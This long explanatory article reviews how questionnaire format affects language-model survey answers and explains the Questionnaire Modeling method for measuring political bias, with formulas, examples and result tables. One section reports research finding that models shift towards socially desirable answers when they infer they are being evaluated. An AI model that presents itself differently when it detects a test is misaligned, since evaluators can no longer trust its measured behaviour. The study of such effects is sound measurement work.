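| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.2 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Phi-4 mini | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
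| Qwen3 4B | 15.2 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.7 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the battery reduced the group distance by about 8% compared with single items, and the other large models improved by similar amounts. Among the small models, batteries helped Phi-4 mini and the small Llama models but made Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B worse.

Individual error hardly changed in most models. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 17.9 points with single items and 17.7 with a battery. Phi-4 mini had the lowest group distance in the experiment, but its predictions with a battery correlated with people's actual ratings at only 0.48, the second-lowest correlation among the ten models. So a lower group distance doesn't mean a model has become better at telling one respondent from another.

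Answers to the question about gays and lesbians improved the most. When Llama 3.3 70B had the other questions in its context, its ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, where many of the human ratings were. Seeing a list of groups may lead the model to compare them instead of making a strong statement about each one, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The methods differed much more in how much computation they needed than in accuracy. The next table shows the calls and tokens for one simulated respondent, and the running time for simulating all 7,530 respondents three times each with Llama 3.3 70B on two H100 GPUs.

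| Presentation | Calls | Input tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

Sequential presentation takes the most compute because every new question comes with the whole conversation so far. Kreutner and colleagues recommend batteries as the default when the prompt includes a long description of a person, if researchers first check the results for their own model and task.

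This recommendation concerns simulated answers, which the researchers could check against real people's answers. There is no equivalent set of correct answers for a model's default opinions. If a chat model supports a higher retirement age when asked directly but opposes it in a battery, the election-survey experiment gives no reason to think the battery answer is more accurate.

### Batching with models from 2026

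More recent experiments have varied the number of questions per prompt, mainly to save money. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCBO* that predicting every usable answer in the latest World Values Survey one question at a time would cost at least $11,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,000 with Claude Fable 5. They tested batches of questions on Qwen3.7 Max, GPT-4.1 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, using surveys from the US, Britain and the World Values Survey. Their prompts included the respondent's profile and some of that person's real answers to other questions.

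Asking questions in batches predicted answers more accurately than asking them one at a time in 46 of 48 comparisons. It also used 58% fewer tokens on average and ran 3 to 14 times as fast. For example, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and one real answer per question, accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 50.6% to 54.3%. That model's accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 questions per batch. Grouping questions at random instead of by topic lowered accuracy, and so did putting them in random order instead of starting with the easiest.

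In a batch of eight, each prediction could draw on eight real answers instead of one, so part of the gain probably came from having more information about the respondent. The model's earlier answers may also have improved its later ones, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a less consistent benefit. They gave older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality test as each person, either in one prompt or one item at a time. The posts helped more clearly in the one-prompt version, but mostly where the error without them was very large. Llama 3.1 8B's error on agreeableness, for example, fell from 1.33 to 0.68 points on a five-point scale. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its error fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

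Batching still changes the answers of much newer models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used a 68-item Lithuanian questionnaire about work, along with profiles of real employees who had completed it. Getting valid answers to such a long questionnaire was no longer a problem. In the main experiment, 99.2% of the calls that did not end in a technical error returned a complete set of valid answers.

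For 30 of the employees, the researchers also split the questionnaire into 3 or 12 separate prompts, using five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Splitting it into three moved the subscale scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt produced a difference of 0.09 with 100 respondents, which suggests a difference of roughly 0.16 by chance with 30. With twelve prompts, the difference reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

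Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say that splitting the prompt made the simulated people less consistent, and they prefer the single prompt. However, they used the single prompt as their reference, so the comparison shows how much the answers changed but not which version was closer to the employees' own answers.

### Socially desirable answers

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* found that this bias grows in language models as the number of questions in the prompt increases. The researchers gave eight models, the newest of which were Claude 3 and Llama 3, a 100-question test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They varied the number of questions per prompt and started a new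 context for each batch.

With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored fairly close to the middle of the five-point scale on every trait. With twenty items per prompt, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift towards the desirable end was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Larger and newer models generally shifted more. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations but Llama 2 by only 0.18.

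The researchers attribute the shift to models inferring that they are being evaluated. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which shifted less, did so only 55% and 45% of the time. When the prompt stated that GPT-4 was taking a Big Five test, a single item produced about the same shift as a batch of five. Because a single item has no earlier answers before it, the effect does not require them.

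GPT-4 may have declined to describe itself when it saw one item at a time, which would also explain part of the evidence. Its single-item scores were close to the midpoint, which is the score a model gets if it declines. A batch of items, or the name of a test, may make it clearer that the task is to describe a personality, and a chat model naturally describes a pleasant one. In that case, the single-item score mostly reflects an absence of answers, so it is not a more honest self-description than the battery score.

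A tendency to agree with every item cannot explain the whole shift. The researchers reverse-coded every item, so that a growing tendency to agree would push scores on most traits in the undesirable direction. The scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 1.22. No other change they tried reduced the shift much, including paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature.

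The researchers suspect that less famous or less value-laden questionnaires would produce a smaller shift. Political questionnaires probably vary in this respect. Most people would agree on which answer looks better when a question is about helping others, but not when it is about the retirement age. The PCT may still be prone to the shift, because it has been online for 25 years and a model could easily identify it from a few propositions.

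Asking one item at a time does not remove the effect of social desirability either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, with a single item in each request, and looked for the main dimension on which the models' answers differed. Based on human ratings of 300 items, this dimension was related partly to whether an item concerned a respondent's inner life, but also substantially to how socially desirable the item was. Two models may therefore score differently on a personality test partly because one tends more strongly towards socially desirable answers.

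One remedy is to offer choices that look equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of personality statements on a nine-point scale. They then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with the ratings in each pair at most 0.18 points apart. The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better and by how much.

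Okada and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each statement has an underlying strength that depends on the respondent's traits, and the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' strengths. This puts different respondents on a common scale. Counting how often respondents preferred each trait's statements would not, because every point for one trait is a point lost for another. Two respondents could then get the same score for agreeableness even if one was much more agreeable than the other.

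They tested the format on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. Those instructions significantly shifted answers towards more desirable ones in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary rating scales, but in only 4 with matched pairs. The pairs recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, although for most models the correlation with the true profile stayed above 0.5.

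Part of this improvement may be due to noise. The rating scales collected 60 answers and the pairs only 30, so the scores from the pairs were probably noisier, which makes any shift harder to detect. Okada and colleagues also studied faking on instruction, whereas GPT-4's scores had shifted without anyone asking it to make a good impression. Using matched pairs for political opinions would raise a further problem, because Okada and colleagues warn that judgments of desirability depend on culture, and two political statements that seem equally respectable to one group of voters may not seem so to another.

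### Conversation history and the order of questions

Keeping the conversation in the context often makes a model's answers more repeatable. Sandhan and colleagues gave their personality test to seven models, with and without the conversation so far. They ran each version three times while changing one feature, such as the order of the options, and counted the items on which all three answers received the same score. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4 Turbo's three scores matched on 45% of items in fresh contexts and on 91% with the conversation. When the instructions changed, keeping the conversation raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of matching items from 13% to 77%.

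With different instructions, however, GPT-4 Turbo's consistency fell from 53% to 33% in conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the conversation on several of the tests. The conversation also changed the models' personality profiles, most of all those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A researcher who switched from single items to a conversation could therefore get a more repeatable but different profile.

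Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) show the effect of model size more clearly in a larger experiment, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They mostly tested open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, asking 71 personality questions in sequence, in 250 different orders. Including the conversation history made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent. The larger group had only four models, so the boundary is approximate.

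The number of questions in each turn may matter too. The earlier study *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024) found that chat history generally made answers more variable, but made large models' answers less variable when each turn contained just one question. Two conversations "with history" can therefore have opposite effects on stability.

Researchers disagree about how much the order of the items matters. In the experiment on socially desirable answers, shuffling the items had almost no effect on the size of the bias. Sandhan and colleagues found that the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were stable whether the items were mixed or grouped by trait. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially with grouped items. Tosato and colleagues (2025) report that reordering alone can cause large shifts, and that the standard deviation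 of answers exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale even in models with over 400 billion parameters.

These findings can be reconciled. The stable results are average scores for a trait, in which shifts on separate items partly cancel out, while Tosato and colleagues calculated standard deviations for each question. A standard deviation of 0.3 is also small. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the other has exactly that much variation. This would seldom change a trait score, but it could easily flip a yes/no answer to a single political question on which the model was close to undecided.

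Reasoning did not solve the problem. In the 2025 experiment, models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave more variable answers when they reasoned first. Yet most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models assigned a higher probability to their answer within each run. This could happen if the reasoning supports different answers on different runs, and the model assigns a high probability to whichever answer it has just supported. If so, a high probability is poor evidence that the model would give the same answer again.

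Refusals may also carry over from one question to the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation affects its later behaviour. Of the three behaviours it examined, refusal persisted the most and hallucination the least, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed much the same pattern as open models. If this also applies to political questionnaires, a model that refuses an early question about abortion could go on to refuse later questions that it would have answered in a fresh context.

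The carryover disappeared in conversations that jumped between unrelated subjects, so mixing the topics of a questionnaire might weaken the effect. Mixing could also make simulated respondents less accurate, since Li and colleagues got their most accurate predictions by keeping related questions together.

### Better measurement or copied answers?

Answers to a questionnaire should be somewhat consistent with each other. A person who wants higher taxes on wealth will probably also want more generous pensions, and a model with a settled political outlook should show similar connections. But a model can also look consistent because it repeats what it has already written.

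Sandhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's answer to every earlier item with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", before asking the next one. The models normally chose C on only two or three of the 120 items. With the altered answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it on about 30 to 35 items, so the content of the questions still determined most of their answers. All four models have since been superseded, and a long row of identical answers is a stronger cue than a normal questionnaire provides, but the result shows that copying earlier answers can completely override the content of the questions.

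Even much weaker copying can produce what looks like a good scale. The usual index of whether the items on a scale belong together is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with the same variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Suppose a model simulates many respondents and answers twenty unrelated questions for each. After the first question, it repeats its first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answers independently, using the response scale in the same way throughout. The first answer then has a correlation of 0.4 with each later one. Two later answers have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because they are related only when both repeat the first. The average over all pairs is 0.184, which gives an alpha of 0.82. Researchers usually consider 0.7 adequate, so these twenty unrelated questions would pass as a reliable scale.

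Reverse-keyed items make this kind of consistency visible. If ten of the twenty questions were reverse-keyed, a repeated "4" would count towards the trait on one item and against it on another. The positive and negative correlations would nearly cancel out, so the average correlation would fall to about zero. This doesn't happen with respondents who answer according to content, because they agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other.

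*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* found nearly this pattern across 29 questionnaires. When models answered, questionnaires with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had weaker average correlations between their items. This relationship was almost perfect for models (−0.95) and weaker for human respondents (−0.41). How a questionnaire is keyed therefore largely determines how coherent a model's answers look.

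The relationship was nearly as strong when each item had its own context, where the model had no earlier answers to copy. In that case, the main cause could instead be a general tendency to agree or to prefer one part of the scale. Asking items separately therefore prevents a model from copying its earlier answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers reflect the content of the questions.

Simulated people can also be more coherent than real ones. In the Lithuanian data, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether related subscales, such as doing one's assigned tasks well and helping out beyond them, could be told apart in the answers. On average across 37 models, 67% of subscale pairs overlapped too much to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the employees' own answers. The researchers suggest that a model may reduce a person to a general quality such as "hardworking", or settle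 on a number early and reuse it for similar statements. They calculated these figures only for the single-prompt version, so it is unclear whether splitting the questionnaire would help.

Putting the whole test into one conversation can improve a model's consistency much more than its accuracy. Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated, which provided an outside standard for accuracy. Using one conversation raised the share of items with three identical answers from about 35% to about 50%, but the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.4, on a measure where random answers scored 8.2.

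There are no annotators to provide a standard for a model's default political opinions, but a researcher can still test whether the model copies its earlier answers. She can ask the questions in sequence, reshuffle them many times, and compare the model's answers to each question when it comes first, with no earlier answers in the context, with its answers when the question comes later. If its answer about the retirement age is the same in both positions, the earlier answers had little influence on it. If the answer moves towards the ones just before it, some of the questionnaire's consistency comes from copying.

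## Questionnaire Modeling: predicting a human respondent's next answer

A model given a half-completed questionnaire tends to continue the pattern of the earlier answers. This tendency is a source of error when the model wrote those answers itself. QM uses this tendency by giving the model a real person's earlier answers and having it predict the next one. The researcher can then compare the prediction with that person's actual answer.

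### The procedure

Haller and colleagues start from a matrix $A$ with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. The entry $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if respondent $i$ answered "yes" to question $j$ and 0 for "no". Their matrix has 192 rows, one per politician, and 67 columns, for the 60 policy questions and 7 attitude statements in the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire. The attitude statements serve as target questions and concern state security, the free market, redistribution of wealth, stay-at-home parenting, digitalization, the punishment of criminals and the environment.

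The procedure for scoring a model on one target question is as follows:

1. Take one politician and write out the 60 policy questions in their original order, each as a message from the user that begins "Please respond with 'yes' or 'no':". After each question, insert the politician's answer as the assistant's reply.
2. Add the target question as a final message from the user, and leave the reply empty.
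3. Read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, and calculate the share of "yes" in their total.
4. Do the same for every politician who took a side on the target question, and average the shares.
5. Subtract the share of those politicians who actually answered "yes".

Under the paper's formal definition, the prompt includes every other question, which would make 66 examples. In the experiment, the researchers left out the other six attitude statements, so each politician's 60 examples are the same for all seven targets. They used a lightly edited version of the official English translation.

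The prompt looks like a conversation in which the model itself has answered sixty questions, with no mention of a politician. The model only has to continue the conversation, so "predicting a respondent's answer" is the researcher's description of the task. Base models get the same chat format, although they weren't trained as chat assistants.

Let $p_i(\text{yes})$ and $p_i(\text{no})$ be the two probabilities when the prompt contains politician $i$'s answers, and let $a_i$ be that politician's real answer to the target question, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With $n$ politicians,

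$$s_i = \frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes}) + p_i(\text{no})}, \qquad \text{bias score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

A positive score means the model overestimates agreement. The range of possible scores depends on the human answers. About 89% of the politicians who took a side agreed that digitalization offers more opportunities than risks, so a model can underestimate agreement with that statement by up to 89 percentage points but overestimate it by only 11.

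For personalization accuracy, the model's prediction $\hat a_i$ is whichever answer has the higher probability:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. If neither answer is among the ten most probable tokens, the prediction counts as wrong, and $s_i$ is undefined because its denominator is zero.

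Haller and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, which left 1,222 of the 1,344 possible pairs of politician and statement. The human share in the formula is therefore the share among politicians who took a side.

### Worked examples

Suppose four politicians have answered the question about state security, and a model assigns the following probabilities.

| Politician | Real answer | $p$(yes) | $p$(no) | Share of "yes" | Prediction |
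|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 | yes |
| Beat | yes | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.60 | yes |
| Chiara | no | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.60 | yes |
| Daniel | no | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.20 | no |

The shares average 0.55, and half of the politicians said "yes", so the bias score is +0.05, or 5 percentage points. The model is wrong only about Chiara, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

The bias score depends on the temperature, which Haller and colleagues set to 1. At temperature zero the model would always give its more probable answer. It would say "yes" for three of the four politicians, so its bias score would be +25 points, but its accuracy would still be 75%.

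Now suppose a different model always puts 51% on the wrong answer. It gives "yes" a share of 0.49 for Anna and Beat and 0.51 for Chiara and Daniel. Its accuracy is zero, but the shares average exactly 0.50, so its bias score is zero too. Haller and colleagues use a case like this to show that accuracy and bias are separate quantities. Conversely, a model that gives "yes" a share of 0.95 for Anna and Beat and 0.45 for Chiara and Daniel is right about all four. It still has a bias score of +20 points, because it puts 95% on its "yes" predictions but only 55% on its "no" predictions.

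The 51% example works only because the politicians are evenly divided. If three of the four had said "yes", the same model's shares would average 0.495 against a human share of 0.75, for a bias score of about −26 points. A model with no information about the respondents, whose predictions stay near 50%, therefore appears unbiased on a divisive question and strongly biased on a lopsided one. It would score about −39 points on the digitalization statement. On the other lopsided statement, about stay-at-home parenting, it would score about +20, because about 70% of the politicians who took a side disagreed. Neither score would reflect an opinion on the topic.

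### Changing the wording of the target question

Haller and colleagues use two paraphrases of the state security statement to illustrate the problem with direct prompting. The first is "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures." The second makes the same claim about a person who "has not committed any crime" and uses "anxious" instead of "fear".

Asked directly, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured "no" for the first wording and "yes" for the second. The base version favoured neither word and spread its probability over many other tokens. With sixty answered questions in the prompt, both versions put most of their probability on "yes" or "no", so a researcher can compare their answers.

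That concentration doesn't show that a model has understood the politician's views, because Haller and colleagues found a similar concentration in a control where they assigned "yes" and "no" to the sixty questions at random. Sixty examples of any kind are enough to teach a model the form of the reply.

To measure the effect of wording more widely, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for paraphrases of each target statement, removed duplicates and drew fifty. Some change the tone, such as one about "clean-handed individuals", so not all of the variation in the answers is necessarily a fault in the model. To save computation, they used only a tenth of the politicians for this test, or about 19. Bias variability is the standard deviation of the bias score over the paraphrases. If $B_k$ is the bias score with paraphrase $k$, $\bar B$ is the average of these scores and $K$ is the number of paraphrases,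 then

$$\text{bias variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (B_k - \bar B)^2}$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the mean, $\bar B$, so it does not compute the standard deviation. For two paraphrases with bias scores of +20 and +30 points, the standard deviation is 5, but the printed formula gives 25.5 because it also counts the size of the bias. The paper's reported results fit the version with the mean subtracted. For example, the paper reports a bias score of −78.7 points and a variability of 0.0 for the instruction-tuned OLMo model on digitalization. The printed formula could give zero only if the bias were zero for every paraphrase.

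Subtracting the mean removes the politicians' real answers to the target question from the calculation, because the human share is the same for every paraphrase. Bias variability therefore measures only how much the model's average prediction varies across paraphrases, and a model can have a low value while being wrong about every politician.

Averaging over politicians probably accounts for part of QM's stability. Suppose a paraphrase makes a model slightly more likely to answer "yes". Direct prompting produces only one prediction, which can swing from almost 0% to almost 100% if the model was already close to switching answers. In QM, the politicians' different answers lead to different predictions, and the paraphrase flips only those that were already close to switching. If it flips 3 predictions out of 19, the average moves by about 16 points. This smoothing requires varied prompts, but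 the model doesn't have to understand the respondents, which may be why random answers made the smaller models about as stable as real answers did.

### Averaging over respondents

Sixty answers from a politician, whether Green or nationalist, will push a model towards the answers that similar politicians give. A single prompt therefore reveals little about the model's bias. Haller and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average over a population from people randomly drawn from it, so that each kind of politician influences the result in proportion to its share of the population.

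The justification is a basic rule of probability. If $C$ stands for a respondent's answers to the other questions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid C)\right] = P(\text{yes})$$

Averaging the probability of "yes" for each pattern of earlier answers, weighted by how often each pattern occurs, gives the overall share of "yes". A model that assigned the correct probability given every politician's earlier answers would therefore have a bias score of zero in a large sample. The earlier answers still affect the average prediction, and the bias score measures how far their average effect is from what it should be.

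Predicting a respondent's next answer from earlier ones works only if people's opinions on different subjects are related and the model has learned some of those relationships. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found evidence for both. GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even when the topics had little in common.

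Averaging can't cancel anything that all the prompts share. The sixty questions come in the same order in every prompt, so the last answered question is always whether Switzerland should return to a strict interpretation of neutrality. In a separate check, Haller and colleagues shuffled the examples and found that the last one strongly influenced the result.

The choice of respondents also affects the score of any imperfect model. Suppose a parliament is split evenly between the left, where 20% agree with a statement, and the right, where 90% do. A model predicts 40% for the left and 70% for the right, so it underestimates the difference between them. The real answers and the predictions both average 55%, so the bias score is zero. If the parliament instead had two left-wing members for every right-wing one, the real answers would average 43% and the predictions 50%. The bias score would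 then be +7 points, even though each group's answers and the model's predictions for them are unchanged.

The 192 politicians are nearly all of the 200 newly elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, but Haller and colleagues use them as a stand-in for the Swiss electorate. According to smartvote, more than 4,900 candidates filled in the questionnaire for the 2023 national elections, and the researchers assume that those who won seats are more representative of voters than the whole field. That is plausible for party strength, but on any one issue politicians can differ from the people who voted for them, and these politicians were answering in public during a campaign. They probably also hold more consistent sets of opinions than most voters, which would make their answers easier to predict. A positive bias score on state security means that the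 model overestimates agreement among these politicians, but it might not overestimate agreement among Swiss voters.

Another objection is that a direct question gets closer to a model's own predispositions. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this but define bias differently. They consider a model more biased if it takes the same side of a polarized issue regardless of the respondent's other answers than if it adapts to them. This definition suits a tool for people of all political views. But it also favors models that go along with whatever opinions appear in their context, which Haller and colleagues concede can be undesirable in itself.

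### Data and cost

QM needs each person's answers to many questions in the same survey, so published percentages are not enough. Smartvote publishes such data, but few other sources do. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to imitate individual respondents, found few suitable surveys. Many had too few questions or covered only general themes, and surveys from different countries rarely had the same questions.

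The formulas also assume yes/no answers, and a third option may cause more trouble than expected. Berdoz and colleagues used a prompt modelled on QM as a baseline for three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The prompt usually contained only the respondent's answers on the same topic as the target question. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which weights each answer option equally, however common it is. On yes/no answers from 18 Swiss candidates, the models scored between 56 and 66, where random guessing would score 50. On German and American data with "neutral" as a third option, they scored between 19 and 28, where random guessing would score 33. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had identical scores on the American data, close to the score for always giving the respondent's most common answer, so both models may have just repeated one answer.

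Dropping the neutral answers, as Haller and colleagues did, avoids this problem but can change who is in the sample. In the American data, respondents on the right chose "neutral" most often, so removing those answers would shift the sample to the left. In the Swiss data, only about 9% of the answers are missing, which limits the possible distortion.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Sixty short questions with their answers total about 2,500 tokens, so scoring a model on all seven statements takes about 3 million tokens, while direct questions need only seven short prompts. The fifty paraphrases add about 6,000 more long prompts, even with a tenth of the politicians. Much of this text is repeated, because all the prompts for one politician begin with the same sixty examples. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 describes how to store and reuse this shared text. Storing it costs 1.25 times the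 normal input rate, and each later use is discounted.

### Closed models and models that reason

Token probabilities are harder to get. Haller and colleagues could read them directly for their smaller open models and for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3.1 405B, which they ran through a commercial service, they could see only the probability of the generated token, so they submitted each prompt several times, forcing a different reply each time, such as "yes" and then "no", and recorded the probability of each. This works only if the service lets the user dictate the reply.

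Newer closed models do not always provide token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring a fixed output format. Newer models have since replaced both, and according to OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, the supported settings differ from model to model, so researchers have to check each model they want to test.

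A researcher without access to token probabilities can let the model write its answers and count them. At temperature one, a model that gives "yes" a 60% share will write it in about 60% of its valid replies, so the average over many politicians estimates the same quantity as the probabilities would give. With one reply for each of 192 politicians, random sampling adds a standard error of at most 3.6 percentage points to the bias score. With ten replies each, the maximum falls to 1.1 points. For personalization accuracy, the researcher would need several replies per politician to see which answer is more common.

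For a model that reasons before answering, counting replies is the better method even where probabilities are available. The model's answer depends on the reasoning it has just written, $r$, so the probability of "yes" for a given politician is an average over everything it might have written:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid C) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid C)\, P(\text{yes} \mid C, r)$$

Suppose the reasoning leads to "yes" in six runs out of ten, and the model then assigns its conclusion a probability near 100%. After a single run, the measured probability of "yes" will be near 100% or near 0%, while the correct figure is 60%. Berdoz and colleagues avoided this by scoring written answers from eight runs at temperature one. Their reasoning models scored 65 to 71 on the Swiss data, better than the QM-style baseline. But they had trained a separate model on each candidate's answers, so the improvement doesn't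 show that reasoning would make QM itself more accurate.

Reasoning may also change the task. A model that answers immediately has little to rely on except the pattern of the conversation. One that reasons first could infer that the sixty answers belong to, say, a Swiss Social Democrat and recall that party's position. It could also decide that the answers are not its own and give its default view. GPT-5.6 has six reasoning-effort settings, from "none" to "max", and the bias score could differ between them, so a researcher would have to report the setting with the score.

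## What the Questionnaire Modeling experiments found

Haller and colleagues ran QM on eight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all eight. QM gave steadier results than direct questions, and the largest model predicted the politicians' answers well. The meaning of the bias scores is less clear, because some of the lowest came from models that predicted badly.

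### Stability across paraphrases

The table shows bias variability in percentage points for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over the seven target statements. For the middle column, the researchers kept the sixty questions in the prompt but replaced the politician's answers with random ones.

| Model | Direct question | QM, random answers | QM, real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
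| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Among the Llama models, QM reduced variability more as size increased, by about 7 points at 8B, 11 at 70B and 19 at 405B. It reduced GPT-3.5's variability by less than 4 points. OLMo's large drop in variability is misleading, because the model answered "no" almost every time under QM.

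The results also differed a great deal from statement to statement.

| Statement | 8B direct | 8B QM | 70B direct | 70B QM | 405B direct | 405B QM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 37.8 | 26.2 | 38.1 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.1 |
| Free market | 15.0 | 22.5 | 36.2 | 7.0 | 44.0 | 5.3 |
| Redistribution | 33.4 | 5.8 | 33.4 | 6.9 | 39.4 | 1.3 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 28.3 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 3.5 |
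| Digitalization | 39.1 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 28.1 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Punishing criminals | 6.6 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Environment | 2.8 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 1.5 |

Direct questions were steadier in 6 of these 21 comparisons. On punishing criminals, they were steadier for all three Llama models and for GPT-3.5. A model whose default answer is close to 0% or 100% "yes" under every wording has almost no variability, while in QM a new wording can still flip the predictions for some politicians.

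For the 405B model, digitalization and state security account for four fifths of the variability that remained in QM, and the other five statements average about 3 points. Variability on digitalization is high, at 38.4 points, the same as if 41 of the fifty wordings led the model to predict "yes" for every politician and the other nine led it to predict "no". A bias score from one wording is therefore weak evidence of the model's bias on digitalization.

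### Random answers as a control

Random answers improved the consistency of Llama 8B, OLMo and GPT-3.5 about as much as real answers did, so the gain for these models probably came from learning the reply format.

This fits earlier work on in-context learning. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* cites *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which tested the effect of showing models the permitted labels separately from the effect of using those labels correctly. Models that had to generate a label scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower when the examples were labeled with random English words than when they were labeled with random choices from the correct set. A follow-up, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), showed that models also learn from how inputs and labels are paired. They did better when arbitrary letters or numbers were used consistently as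 labels than when ordinary labels were assigned at random.

The larger Llama models seem to have used both kinds of information. For the 405B model, variability fell by about 10 points with random answers and by another 8 with real ones. The further drop was large on redistribution, from 12.9 points with random answers to 1.3 with real ones, and on stay-at-home parenting, from 18.6 to 3.5. Variability on digitalization did not drop further, at 36.6 with random answers and 38.4 with real ones.

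A likely reason is that a politician's other answers help a lot in predicting their view on redistribution but very little in predicting their view on digitalization, since 89% of those who took a side agreed with the digitalization statement. When the examples don't help, the model has little information to use except the wording.

Random and real answers also led to different bias scores, even where the variability was similar. The score changed sign in two cases, the base version of Llama 70B on the environment and Llama 405B on the free market. In those cases, a researcher who looked only at stability could have reported opposite biases depending on which kind of context they used.

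### Example order and prompt length

Haller and colleagues shuffled the sixty examples into six new orders, three of which kept the original last example in place. They also removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples, again with and without the original last one.

The last example strongly influenced the predictions in both experiments. Shortening the prompt seemed to affect them more than reordering it did, but shortening also changes which examples are left, so the researchers could not tell whether length or content was responsible.

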